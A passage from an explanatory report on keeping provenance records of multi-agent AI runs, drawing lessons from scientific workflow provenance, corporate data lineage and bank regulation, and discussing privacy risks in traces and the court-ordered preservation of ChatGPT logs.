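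The operator also has to protect the record and eventually delete it. Suppose the opening message to each of the seven agents includes the homeowner's address. A log of full inputs will then contain the address at least 330 times, once for every model call, while a store that keeps each message once may contain it only seven times. Deletion is more complicated if the store shares text between customers. Two homeowners' records might refer to the same copy of a web page, so the operator can delete the page only when neither record needs it. Yu and colleagues warn that an operator who removes a reference must also remove the text if no other record uses it. They also recommend a separate store for each customer, because matching hashes can reveal that two customers' records contain the same text. Laminar removes duplicates only within a single run, which avoids sharing text between customers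 and, according to Robert, still achieves more than 95% of the benefit.

Sources disagree somewhat about what limits record-keeping in practice. Robert blames the size of traces for slow debugging tools, rising bills and monitoring services that keep data for 7 days instead of 90. That is plausible for a service that stores every copy and has to load it quickly, but removing duplicates would solve most of the problem. Yu and colleagues worry less about the price of disks than about the obligations that come with keeping data, including any legal retention periods. Their view fits current practice better, since OpenTelemetry's defaults and Anthropic's routine monitoring both leave out content at least partly for privacy.

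Security and deletion are therefore probably the main obstacles to keeping a full record, while the cost of review limits how much an operator can do with it. Reading every record once, even with a cheap model, would add about 30% to the input cost of generating the answers.

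## What does provenance in scientific workflows teach?

Scientists were dealing with unreadably long records well before AI agents existed. Since the early 2000s they have used workflow systems, which run an analysis as a series of linked steps and pass each step's results to the next. The software that runs them, the workflow engine, starts each program and moves the data, so it can log the whole process. Two decades of these logs are the closest precedent for agent records, although agents differ from workflows in important ways, since they choose their own steps, give varying outputs and pass each other free text.

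### The plan and the record

Davidson, Cohen-Boulakia and colleagues, in *Provenance in Scientific Workflow Systems*, use the example of a workflow that works out how a set of biological sequences evolved. It has six steps:

1. Align the sequences.
2. Refine the alignment.
3. Choose a random number to start the search.
4. Search for the simplest evolutionary trees that fit.
5. Decide whether the search has covered enough possibilities, and if not, go back to step 3.
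6. Combine the trees into a consensus tree.

This plan contains the loop only once, but the record of a run has separate entries for each pass. If the engine runs the loop twice, step 4 appears twice in the record, each time with its own trees. Researchers call the plan prospective provenance and the record retrospective provenance. The record also has details that no plan could contain, such as how long the run took and whether it succeeded.

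The subsidy run was only partly planned in advance. The operator's code may have required a citation check after the writing, but the lead agent decided during the run to split the question into four, and each search agent chose its pages as it went. The operator can save the lead agent's plan, including any revisions, and an auditor can compare it with the trace. This comparison is less informative than for a workflow, because an instruction like "find the maximum grant" is compatible with almost any sequence of searches, including the one that led to the 2024 page.

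Recording by the workflow engine applies much better to AI agents. Many workflow systems log when each step starts and ends and what data it reads and writes, then infer from the order of these events which results depend on which. The steps don't have to report anything. Similarly, the software that runs the agents can log a page fetch or a handoff without relying on the model to report it.

The inference from those events is weaker for agents. The engine treats each step as a black box, so anything a step read before producing a result counts as a possible source of it. That works fairly well for a program that reads one alignment and writes another, but the writer in the subsidy run had 200 items in its context, and all of them would count. COMAD, an extension of the Kepler workflow system, suggests a partial remedy. The designer declares which data each step may read, and the engine routes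 everything else around that step unchanged. If the subsidy software had made the writer draft the section on amounts in a separate call, with note 2 as the only note, notes 1, 3 and 4 could not have influenced claim 12, but the writer could not have spotted a conflict between two notes.

### From rival systems to a shared vocabulary

Kepler was one of several systems in which provenance records developed in the 2000s. Taverna, which dates from 2003, let scientists draw links between steps on a screen. Many of those steps were web services run by other institutions. VisTrails, designed for exploring and visualising data, recorded each run of a workflow and each change a scientist made to it.

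Each system kept its own kind of record. From 2006, researchers compared them in a series of Provenance Challenges, in which teams used their own software to answer the same questions. *Addressing the Provenance Challenge using ZOOM*, by Cohen-Boulakia, Biton and colleagues, describes one entry. By the second challenge, 14 systems had supplied sample logs. The challenges led to a common vocabulary, the Open Provenance Model, and W3C's PROV followed in 2013.

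PROV did not make the records interchangeable. Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2023), in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*, list several extensions of PROV for workflows that differ in granularity and in how they represent a plan. Typically, only one workflow system supported each extension. A later format, CWLProv, was meant to be more general, but when they wrote, only one tool supported it. CWLProv records every step and all the intermediate data, which is difficult for systems that decide what to run partly in response to the data. Leo and colleagues suspect this difficulty is a main reason for its low adoption. Agents decide far more during a run than those systems do, so a format that requires a complete list of steps would probably work even less well for them.

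Leo and colleagues' alternative, Workflow Run RO-Crate, requires minimal information and offers three levels of detail. A crate is a folder that holds a run's inputs, outputs and code, along with one file that describes them and how they relate.

| Profile | What it describes | How it would fit the subsidy run |
|---|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | One or more programs that contributed to a result, with no plan required | Each search, the writing and the check, linked by the notes and the draft |
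| Workflow Run Crate | One run of a predefined workflow, treated as a single action | The question, the report and the version of the product |
| Provenance Run Crate | The same, with each step described separately | Poorly, because most of the steps were not defined in advance |

The simplest profile suits agents best. In Leo and colleagues' example, a user takes the first ten lines of a file with one command and sorts them with another. Nobody wrote a workflow, but the two actions are connected because the first command's output is the second's input. The search agents and the writer are connected in the same way, because the writer takes the search agents' output as its input.

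In this profile, the "agent" behind an action must be a person or an organisation, and any software is the "instrument". Search agent 2 would be an instrument of the company that operates it. Souza and colleagues' PROV-AGENT instead treats the AI system as an agent. The choice affects who appears responsible for an action, so companies that share records would need to agree on one approach.

The Workflow Run RO-Crate working group now lists eight implementations, including those of the popular systems Galaxy and Nextflow. Four, Galaxy's among them, use the middle profile, which leaves out individual steps. If seven agents wrote a report, such a record would identify the product but not which agent made a mistake. Still, several independent systems can now write records that the same software can read, which was rare with earlier formats. A shared vocabulary for agents also looks feasible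 if it requires little of the systems that use it.

### User views

A shared format does not make a record shorter. *On user views in scientific workflow systems*, by Davidson, Chen and colleagues, cites an estimate that provenance can take up ten times as much space as the original input data. The paper proposes the user view, a simplified graph in which several steps appear as one. The user marks the steps that matter, and the system groups the rest around them.

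In the evolutionary tree example, a user, Joe, marks steps 2, 4 and 6. The system groups step 1 with step 2, groups steps 3 and 5 with step 4, and leaves step 6 alone, so Joe sees three boxes instead of six. The unrefined alignment disappears because it passed only between steps 1 and 2, which are now in the same box. Another user, Mary, marks only steps 2 and 6. For her, the whole tree search becomes part of step 6, so she sees neither the loop nor the individual trees.

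Biton, Cohen-Boulakia and Davidson (2007), in *Zoom*UserViews*, present a system, ZOOM, that builds these views automatically under three conditions:

1. Each group contains at most one marked step, which gives the group its meaning.
2. Grouping neither adds nor removes a dependency between marked steps, whether direct or indirect.
3. The view hides as much of the remaining detail as possible.

When a user asks where a result came from, ZOOM works backwards through the full record to find every step and item behind it. It then removes the items that passed only between steps in the same group, and replaces the steps with the names of their groups. Users can mark or unmark a step at any time, and ZOOM redraws the graph.

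The number of boxes depends on the shape of the workflow. Biton, Davidson and colleagues, in *Optimizing User Views for Workflows*, prove that a user who marks k steps never needs more than

(2^(k−1) − k)² + k

groups, however large the workflow is, and that some workflows need exactly that many. With five marked steps, the limit is 126 groups, which is hardly a simplification. But if the workflow only splits into branches that later rejoin, in a neatly nested way, the limit falls to 2k − 3, or seven groups for five marked steps. Many real workflows have this shape, and so does the subsidy run, where the work splits into four searches that rejoin at the writer. If the search agents had also sent each other messages along the way, the lower limit might no longer apply.

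Suppose the homeowner marks the writing and the citation check. The smallest view has two boxes, because the lead agent's plan and all four searches can go in the same box as the writing. This hides note 2, so the 2024 page appears to go straight into the writing box. The view meets all three conditions, but it makes it look as if the writer misread the page. If the homeowner also marks search 2, the view gains a third box and shows note 2 again.

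Joe could mark sensible steps because he knew before the run what each one did, and ZOOM could apply his choice to every later run of the same workflow. The homeowner doesn't know which step went wrong, and the next report may have different steps. An operator could work around this by marking every handoff that carries a disputed claim, but it would have to build the view separately for each run, after the run had finished.

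### How grouping can mislead

An operator could use a simpler rule and merge all the agents with the same job, so that the four searches become one box labelled "research". The diagram below shows two of the searches, with arrows that follow the data from source to claim.

```
Full record
  2024 rates page → search 2 → note 2 → claim 12 (amount)
  news story      → search 3 → note 3 → claim 7 (deadline)

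After merging the two searches
  2024 rates page ─┐            ┌─ note 2 → claim 12 (amount)
                   ├→ research ─┤
  news story      ─┘            └─ note 3 → claim 7 (deadline)
```

In the merged version, a path leads from the 2024 rates page to claim 7, although search agent 3 never saw that page. Anyone who learned that the page was out of date might withdraw the deadline in claim 7, which is correct. Another false path leads from the news story to claim 12, so a reader could easily think that two sources support the $5,000 figure, when it came from one misread page.

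Sun, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting and resolving unsound workflow views for correct provenance analysis*, call a view unsound if it doesn't preserve the flow of data between tasks. For any two boxes G and H in a sound view, the following must hold:

G leads to H in the view only if some g in G leads to some h in H in the full record

A box can be a single page, a single claim, or a group of steps. Here the page leads to claim 7 in the view but not in the full record, so the view is unsound.

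Software can check each group separately. A group can't create a false path if every step that receives data from outside the group leads to every step that sends data out of it. Search 2 receives the rates page and search 3 sends out note 3, but search 2 doesn't lead to search 3, so "research" fails the check. A group made of search 2 and the lead agent's planning step would pass if the planning step's only outside input was the homeowner's question and the planning step led to everything that left the group.

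The obvious repair is to split the group. Splitting every group into single steps always works but undoes all the simplification, so the aim is to change as little as possible. *WOLVES*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, describes a system that finds unsound groups and corrects them. Finding the smallest correction is NP-hard (no known method is fast on every large case), so the system lets the user choose between two forms of correction. In *Generating sound workflow views for correct provenance analysis* (2011), Liu, Davidson and Chen also build minimal sound views from scratch, starting from the steps the user cares about.

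Soundness is just as useful for agents, but it only prevents errors that the grouping introduces. A step-level log records that the writer received all four notes and produced all 30 claims, so it already connects the 2024 page to claim 7 through the writer. Merging the searches therefore adds no false path between a page and a claim, and the view would pass the soundness test for claims but still mislead the reader. To prevent this, the operator needs links between individual notes and claims, and those links are inferred. A view should mark which of its links are inferred so that readers don't mistake them for recorded ones.

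### Did anyone use the records?

There is much more evidence that scientific software produced provenance records than that scientists consulted them. The Provenance Challenges tested whether systems could answer questions the organisers set. Leo and colleagues collected 11 questions from interested users and developers, and confirmed that they could be answered from sample records. Both exercises show that the records can be useful, but neither measures how often scientists opened one when they doubted a result. Implementation counts do not measure this either, because a system can write records that nobody reads.

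The early researchers knew that access was a problem. Davidson and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear what a language for querying provenance should offer, and wanted one that used concepts familiar to scientists. In *Best practices for workflow design*, Hettne, Wolstencroft and colleagues recommended ten habits for keeping workflows usable, such as describing every step and supplying example data. They ended by asking how to convince users that the effort is worthwhile in the long run. An operator that records agents automatically avoids most of that effort, but it still has to give people a reason to look at the records.

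### Could anyone rerun old workflows?

Whether old workflows still work is easier to measure, and many don't. *Why workflows break* (Zhao, Gomez-perez and colleagues, 2012) studied Taverna workflows that scientists had shared on the public site myExperiment. *Provenance and data differencing for workflow reproducibility analysis* (Missier, Woodman and colleagues, 2014) reports that the study covered about 100 workflows written between 2007 and 2012, and that more than 80% of them either failed to run or didn't produce the expected results. Hettne and colleagues, some of whom worked on the study, give the figure as "as much as 80%". They list four main causes: outside services that changed or vanished, missing example data, a missing software environment, and too little description.

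Newer systems package each step with the software it needs. In *Automatic Reproduction of Workflows in the Snakemake Workflow Catalog and nf-core Registries*, Grayson, Marinov and colleagues (2023) tested whether workflows from two public collections would run without crashing. For comparison, the table includes figures from a study of Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code with its results), taken from *Towards FAIR protocols and workflows*.

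| Collection | Ran without crashing | Gave the same or expected results |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 Taverna workflows | Not reported separately | Under 20% |
| nf-core workflows | 51% | Not tested |
| Snakemake catalog workflows | 11% | Not tested |
| Over 1.4 million notebooks | 24% | 4% |

The 11% figure is partly due to missing instructions. The nf-core collection has a standard way to start a test run, while many Snakemake workflows failed because the automated test had no example data to give them. A person could probably have got some of them working. But a run that finishes can still give a wrong answer, so even 51% is an upper limit on how many of those workflows reproduced their results in this test.

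Workflows also go out of date even when no one changes them. *Reusability Challenges of Scientific Workflows* (2023), a study of Galaxy, found that 12% of workflows contained obsolete tools and 39% needed updated tools before they could be reused. Entire workflow systems can also be discontinued. Taverna's developers voted to retire it in 2020 because work on it had stopped, according to *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020).

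A good trace doesn't prevent any of this. *Cloud Infrastructure Provenance Collection and Management to Reproduce Scientific Workflow Execution* (2018) explains that provenance systems can store how a result came about without keeping copies of the workflow, services and data behind it. Missier and colleagues' platform, e-Science Central, keeps old versions of all three. An operator of agents could do the same for its instructions, its code and the pages its agents read. Anyone could then check claim 12 against a saved copy of the 2024 page without rerunning anything.

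The model is harder to preserve. If the operator rents it from another company, that company may change or withdraw it. Taverna workflows broke because they relied on outside services of this kind.

### Comparing two runs

When a rerun gives a different result, someone has to find out why. Missier and colleagues write a workflow run as

tr = exec(W, d, ED, wfms)

where tr is the trace, W the workflow, d the input data, ED the external dependencies, such as web services and databases, and wfms the workflow system. Any of the four may have changed since the first run. Their program, PDIFF, follows the two traces in parallel and looks for the points where the data begins to differ. If a database had returned different sequences, for example, PDIFF should find the difference there, before it spreads to the alignment and the tree.

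PDIFF can match the two traces because workflow steps have fixed types. "Refine alignment" does the same kind of job in every run and has named inputs and outputs. But two agent steps called "search" may have different aims, and the number of such steps may change from run to run. Wu and colleagues' AgentTrails therefore matches calls on several kinds of similarity, which is more flexible but makes mistakes more likely.

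Results are also hard to compare. PDIFF lets users define what counts as the same, so two statistical models with slightly different numbers can still match. Grayson and colleagues found that the most common output shared by different versions of a workflow was unstructured text, and that only 25% of nf-core workflows had outputs that could be compared as tables. Agents' reports are nearly all free text. A word-for-word comparison would find a difference in almost every rerun, so a person or another model has to judge whether two sentences make the same claim.

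VisTrails offers developers a more useful idea. It logs every edit to a workflow, so it can list the edits that turned one version into another instead of comparing their structures, which can take impractically long for large workflows. An operator could keep a similar history of changes to its agents' instructions, tools and models. If reports on subsidies got worse after a certain date, the history would show what changed around then.

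It wouldn't explain why two runs of the same version differ, as agents' runs normally do. Missier and colleagues' formula has no term for chance, and a formula for agents' runs would need one even if the operator had preserved everything else. W also isn't fixed at the start, because the agents decide much of it during the run.

Rerunning therefore can't prove that a record is accurate. Suppose the subsidy system misreads the page in one run out of ten. Even if the original record is accurate, a single rerun will give $3,500 nine times out of ten, and an operator could cite that result as evidence that its system doesn't make the mistake. If the rerun does give $5,000, the figure might have come from a different page. Repeated reruns can be used to estimate how often the system makes an error, or to test whether claim 12 depends on note 2, but they can't establish what happened on the day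 the homeowner asked. Only a record from that day can, so protecting records from later tampering is more important for agents than it was for workflows.

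## What does data lineage in companies teach?

Companies keep a similar record, called data lineage, of which datasets and jobs produced the data behind their sales figures, dashboards and reports to regulators. If a revenue figure looks wrong, an analyst can follow the lineage back through earlier tables to find the source of the error. An engineer who wants to change a table can follow the lineage forwards to find out what would break. The operator of the subsidy system could likewise trace claim 12 back to the 2024 rates page, then look forwards for other reports that relied on that page.

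### How OpenLineage works

OpenLineage is an open standard that lets different data tools report lineage in one format. Its *Object Model* has three basic elements. A job is a defined piece of work, such as a script that copies a table. A run is one occurrence of that job, so a nightly script has a new run every day. A dataset is usually a table or a file. Further detail goes into facets, optional blocks of information attached to a job, run or dataset. For example, one facet holds the text of a query, and another holds the version of the job's source code.

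The software that schedules or executes a job sends an event when a run starts and another when it finishes, both with the same run ID. Later events add to earlier ones, because the list of tables a job uses may not be available at the start. The query engine Presto, for instance, lists a query's inputs and outputs only in the completion event, according to Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026). A lineage server then combines the events into a graph. The graph connects a job that writes a table to a job that reads it, provided both tools use the same name for the table. OpenLineage therefore bases each dataset's name on its physical location.

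This model suits agents fairly well. Search agent 2 would be a job, its search for this homeowner would be a run, and a "parent" facet would link that run to the lead agent's. The rates page and note 2 would be datasets. OpenLineage events are meant to record which data each job read and wrote, which a default OpenTelemetry trace leaves out.

### Reading lineage from a query

Suppose the subsidy office uses this query to add up the year's grants in each region:

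```
SELECT region, SUM(amount) AS total_paid FROM grants
WHERE year = 2026 GROUP BY region
```

Software can tell from the code alone which columns affect the result.

| Column in the result | Column in the grants table | Type of link |
|---|---|---|
| region | region | Direct: copied unchanged |
| total_paid | amount | Direct: added up |
| Both | year | Indirect: decides which rows count |
| Both | region | Indirect: defines the groups |

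A link is direct if the output value comes from the source column, and indirect if the source column only affects which values appear or how they combine. The year column's link is indirect because the year affects every total but never appears in the result. Search agent 2's note similarly left out the year of the rates. If nobody updated the filter in January, the totals would look normal but cover the wrong year. An analyst could use the lineage to trace the totals to the year column, then find the old value in the facet with the query's text.

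*LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) describes a tool that extracts these links. The tool turns the query into a tree and works up from the source tables. All the columns in the grants table start as candidates. The tool marks columns in the filter and the grouping as referenced, and columns in the SELECT list as contributing. An input column belongs to an output column's lineage if changing the input could change the output. This test resembles checking whether claim 12 would remain without note 2, but it needs no reruns, because the rules of SQL determine which columns can affect the output.

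Even so, tools make mistakes with ordinary SQL. In Zhang, Miao and Wang's example, an engineer at an online shop has to find everything that a change to a table's "page" column might affect. It could affect 12 columns in three other tables. The tool SQLLineage included columns that didn't belong and missed others, partly because one query used an asterisk, which means "all columns", instead of naming them. GPT-4o found the three columns that contained page data but missed those affected indirectly. Newer models may do better, but indirect links are easy to miss because the changed data never appears in the affected column.

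Indirect links can also clutter a record. OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* gives the example of a query that sorts deliveries by duration and keeps only the slowest. Two date columns determine the order, so they affect all four output columns. By default, the integration for Spark, a data-processing engine, records this as eight links. OpenLineage recommends a setting that instead links each date column once to the whole output table, which takes only two links. Similarly, an agent record could link the writer's standing instructions, which may affect every claim, once to the report instead of separately to each of its 30 claims.

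### Steps that the tool can't read

Many pipelines include steps written in general-purpose code. Airflow, a widely used scheduler, has a task type called PythonOperator that can run any Python code. Apache Airflow's *Supported classes* calls it a "black box" because the scheduler usually can't detect what data the code reads or writes. An undated post by OpenLineage called PythonOperator the most-used task type in Airflow and listed support for it as future work.

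Airflow can now partly fix this by recording what passes through supported hooks, which are the connectors code usually uses to reach databases and file stores. If a Python task reads one file and writes another, the lineage can include both files, but it doesn't show how the code turned one into the other.

A model call is opaque in the same way, because there is no query to parse. Anything in the writer's context could have changed the output, so we still have to consider all 6,000 possible links between items and claims.

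OpenLineage has long handled unclear cases by assuming that every input feeds every output. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, gives the example of a job that copies table A into C and table B into D. This assumption produces four links, two of them false. The paper proposes a facet in which the job lists its real links. The facet can also describe data that passes directly from one job to another without being saved as a dataset, as agents' notes often do. OpenLineage previously couldn't express this. Its *Lineage Job Facet* now documents the facet and says that receiving software should not add the all-to-all links when a job supplies its own.

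The facet would work well for recording search agent 2's handoff to the writer, which the software can observe. It could also store the link between note 2 and claim 12, but it would provide no way to identify that link.

Database research offers a useful definition of lineage for cases that can be tested. *Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (2024) defines the lineage of an output row as a minimal set of input rows that can produce it, or all such sets if there are several. Under that definition, if either of two notes was enough for claim 12, a record would keep both, whereas a minimal graph would drop one. The paper extends lineage to pipelines with custom functions, so it can sometimes be traced through code outside SQL. Unlike a typical custom function, though, a model may give different outputs for the same input.

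### How complete are the records?

There seem to be no reliable independent figures for how much of a typical company's data its lineage tools cover. Simply counting recorded jobs would overstate coverage. According to Airflow's documentation, nearly every task sends an event, even if Airflow can't identify the task's data, so an unsupported task appears in the graph without inputs or outputs. A company could have a record of every job and still be unable to trace a number through many of them.

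Keeping the records current is also difficult. *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale* (2025) reports that companies' descriptions of their data quickly go out of date. To test whether language models could recover lineage from code, the researchers had to annotate 1,700 lineages by hand across 50 real pipeline scripts. Each script had an average of 34 lineages, and a later edit to the script could invalidate any of them. Software that records lineage at each run avoids this problem, at least for the steps it can read.

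### Banks and BCBS 239

Banking provides better evidence, because regulators have spent more than a decade asking large banks to trace their data. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that many banks' systems weren't good enough to manage risk across the whole business. For instance, a bank might need to know quickly how much one group of clients owed to all the bank's subsidiaries. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles on collecting and reporting such data, known as BCBS 239. It expected the largest banks to comply by 2016.

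In the latest official count, which uses data from June 2022, 2 of 31 banks fully complied with all the principles (Basel Committee, *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation*, 2023). The number of fully compliant banks has not risen steadily. Three banks complied at the end of 2017, according to *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation*, and none did in the committee's 2020 report.

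The count may understate how well banks track data lineage. Most ratings on individual principles were "largely compliant" or better, and a bank could miss full compliance because its reports were late or its board paid too little attention. Stricter inspections may also explain some of the lower ratings. Still, the committee says that several banks lacked a complete record of lineage, which made it harder to find defects in their data and to get their systems to work together.

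The committee attributes the delays largely to old, fragmented computer systems and manual work. Many banks' improvement programmes had too little money, too narrow a scope or too little attention from senior management. Banks underestimated how much their projects depended on one another, and some later extended the work to more subsidiaries and types of risk. Supervisors rarely used their strongest measures, such as requiring extra capital, and some countries never made the principles binding. It is therefore unclear what a strictly enforced rule would have achieved.

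Banks also tended to rate themselves more highly than their supervisors did. Some had considered themselves fully compliant for years, usually because they read the principles narrowly, even while they were running long programmes to repair their data. So an AI company's statement that it records the whole agent chain would also need outside checking.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reached similar conclusions. Its *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) describes a review of 25 banks, begun in 2016, in which none fully followed BCBS 239. Many took 40 or more working days to produce a monthly risk report. On its *Priorities & risks* page for 2027 to 2029, the ECB still asks banks to fix serious weaknesses in this area.

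When the ECB consulted on its guide, banks asked how detailed lineage had to be. Solidatus, which sells lineage software, quotes the ECB's reply that a map of which systems exchange data is not enough. The ECB wants lineage for individual data attributes, roughly equivalent to columns, but only for the critical data behind a bank's main risk indicators.

### Applying this to agents

The clearest lesson, as with scientific workflows, is to build recording into the software that runs the agents. OpenLineage provides shared integrations that collect lineage data from schedulers and data engines, so individual projects don't have to keep up with changes in those tools themselves. Agent frameworks could share integrations in the same way.

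The record also needs identifiers that stay the same across tools and companies. Web pages can change, so a page's identifier has to include the version. OpenLineage has a facet for versions, and an agent record could use a hash of the saved page. Agents need stable names too, or one agent could appear in the graph as several.

Companies can then add detail gradually. OpenLineage requires only a small core and leaves the rest to optional facets. Obuchowski and colleagues expect the change to explicit links to take years, so they propose software that translates between the old and new forms. But receiving systems can be stricter than the standard. According to Google Cloud's *OpenLineage mapping*, for example, its service won't import column-level links without a field describing the transformation. The ECB's focus on critical data suggests that agent operators should start with the most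 important claims. In the subsidy report, claims about amounts, deadlines and eligibility should get detailed records before the introductory sentences do.

Someone also has to be responsible for the gaps. In one bank that the Basel Committee describes, each stage of the data's path has a named owner, who explains what the data means and fixes errors in it. The ECB expects one or two members of a bank's top management to be responsible for the whole system. If the outside company's agent returns a list of approved installers without sources, the record should show that the sources are missing, and a named person at the operator should have to get them or warn the homeowner.

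*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a version of lineage for agents that runs from the source data through retrieval and inference to a decision, an action and its effects. It has minimum information at each stage and one entry per handoff. This would preserve note 2 as a separate step between the page and the report if the entry included the note's content or a reference to it.

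### Where the comparison fails

A company can usually read a pipeline's code before running it. The grants query uses the same columns every night, so one check of its lineage stays valid until someone edits the query or the table. The agents, however, choose which pages to read during each run, so an operator can find past reports that used the 2024 page but can only estimate how many future reports will use it.

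Table columns also keep the same names from day to day, so a lineage tool can trace an error across reports. A label like "Claim 12" applies to only one report, so someone would have to search other reports for the same mistake by its meaning.

The biggest difference is that people who trace a number through data lineage can also recalculate it. If a total is wrong, an analyst with the grants table and the query can find the rows or the filter responsible. The equivalent record for claim 12 would lead to the right page and the right agent, but it would contain no rule that turned "2024 maximum: $5,000" into "the grant pays up to $5,000".

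## What does the record expose that should stay private?

No formula connects the 2024 rates page to claim 12, so an investigator has to read the notes, pages and instructions behind the claim. These parts of the record are also the most likely to contain secrets.

### Whose secrets are in a trace?

Suppose the homeowner mentioned an address and an income, and uploaded an energy bill. Another company runs search agent 4, which looks for approved installers. The trace might then contain:

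| Whose secret | What the trace might contain |
|---|---|
| The homeowner | The question, the address, the income and the bill |
| People named in web pages | A family in the news story that search agent 3 opened |
| The operator | The agents' instructions, the way the lead agent splits up a question, and the key to a paid database |
| The installers company | Its agent's replies, which may reveal how it ranks installers |

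The database access key is the most urgent problem, because anyone who reads it can use the database until the operator cancels the key. The family in the news story has the least control, since they never used the system and probably don't know the trace exists.

Chen and colleagues avoided most of these risks when they released their benchmark of failed runs. They took the tasks from public sources, used a browser without cookies or history, filtered out file paths and personal identifiers, and inspected every trace by hand. An operator with a million real customers a day can't take all of these precautions.

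### Why several agents expose more than a chat

A chat log contains what the user typed and what the model replied. A trace also contains the messages between agents, which the user never sees and which agents may write less carefully. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested systems in which a coordinating agent gives work to others. Messages between agents leaked private data at a rate of 68.8%, compared with 27.2% for final answers. Checking only the answers would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

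Some of this happens because agents pass on more than they need to. *AgentRaft* (2026) uses the term "data over-exposure" for an agent sending data that the user did not mean to share and the task does not require. If the lead agent forwards the homeowner's whole message to search agent 4, the installers company receives the income as well as the location. That company then has its own copy, and the companies that supply its model and monitor its software may have copies too. If the operator deletes its own record, the other copies remain.

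Agents also write down things the user never said. The energy bill might include a discount for medical equipment, and the agent researching eligibility might note that somebody in the house is probably ill. The note could be wrong, and the homeowner can't correct it without seeing it. In Flanagan's travel example, a list of airline websites reveals little about a person, but the instructions to an agent might reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

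### Module privacy

Hiding an agent's instructions may not be enough to protect the operator's methods. Davidson, Khanna and colleagues studied this problem in scientific workflows in *Provenance Views for Module Privacy* (2010). A workflow's owner might want to share the record of an analysis but keep one step secret, such as a program that estimates the risk of a genetic disorder. Anyone who sees enough of the program's inputs and outputs can predict its results without seeing the code.

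Their worked example is a step with two inputs and three outputs, each of which is 0 or 1. Four rows describe everything it does:

| Input a1 | Input a2 | Output a3 | Output a4 | Output a5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Records of four different runs would therefore reveal the whole step. To prevent this, the owner hides certain columns in the record of every run. Suppose the owner hides a2 and a4, and a reader wants to know the output for the input (0, 0). The reader can see two rows where a1 is 0. One has a3 = 0 and a5 = 1, and the other has a3 = 1 and a5 = 0, but the reader can't tell which had a2 = 0. In either row a4 could be 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible outputs.

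Davidson and colleagues call a step Γ-private (Γ is the Greek letter gamma) if, for every input x,

|OUT_x| ≥ Γ

OUT_x is the set of outputs that x could have, given the visible columns. If Γ is 4, a reader who knows only the record has at most a one-in-four chance of guessing the right output.

Which columns the owner hides matters more than how many. Hiding a4 and a5 also leaves four possible outputs for every input. Hiding both inputs leaves only three possible outputs, because the reader can see that the step produces only three different combinations of outputs.

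Every hidden column makes the record less useful, so the owner looks for the set of columns that reaches the required Γ with the least total loss of usefulness. Finding that set is NP-hard for whole workflows. It is harder still if the workflow includes steps that everyone understands, such as converting a file to another format, because a reader who sees the converted file may be able to work out the hidden original. *A Propagation Model for Provenance Views of Public/Private Workflows* (2012) solves this by extending the hiding through such steps, which leaves even less in the record. Adding random noise, a common way to protect statistics, wouldn't work here because people use provenance to reproduce results and need exact values.

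AI agents face this threat too, but the Γ-privacy guarantee mostly doesn't apply to them. A competitor with thousands of traces would have thousands of pages paired with search agent 2's notes on them, and could use these to train a model to imitate the agent or to work out roughly what its instructions say. Γ-privacy assumes that a step always gives the same output for the same input and that the reader knows nothing else about the step. But a model can turn one page into many different notes that nearly all mean the same thing, so a thousand possible outputs might hide very little. Readers also know enough to guess roughly what a note on grant amounts will say.

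Requiring the owner to hide the same columns in every run is also awkward, because an investigator needs note 2 to explain claim 12. But the danger to the operator comes from publishing notes from thousands of runs, and showing one note to one homeowner reveals very little about how the agent works.

### What happened to ChatGPT's logs

Stored conversations can be used for a purpose that neither the company nor its users intended. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of whether it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

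According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most businesses that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It required OpenAI to keep deleted chats, which the company normally erases within 30 days. The order did not affect businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers.

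The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data it had set aside.

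The publishers also sought older conversations. They first requested 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted 20 million as a first step, according to their July 2026 motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million in anonymised form, as Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025) reported.

OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's rejection of that offer in January 2026 and dismissed the objection that the handover would invade users' privacy. In the passage that the News Plaintiffs quote, Stein reasoned in part that users had given the conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and that OpenAI kept them in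 the normal course of business. So routinely keeping a record can weaken the argument that it should stay private.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs dating from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. The two sides first had to agree on how to remove identifying details. The publishers have since asked for sanctions, alleging among other things that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

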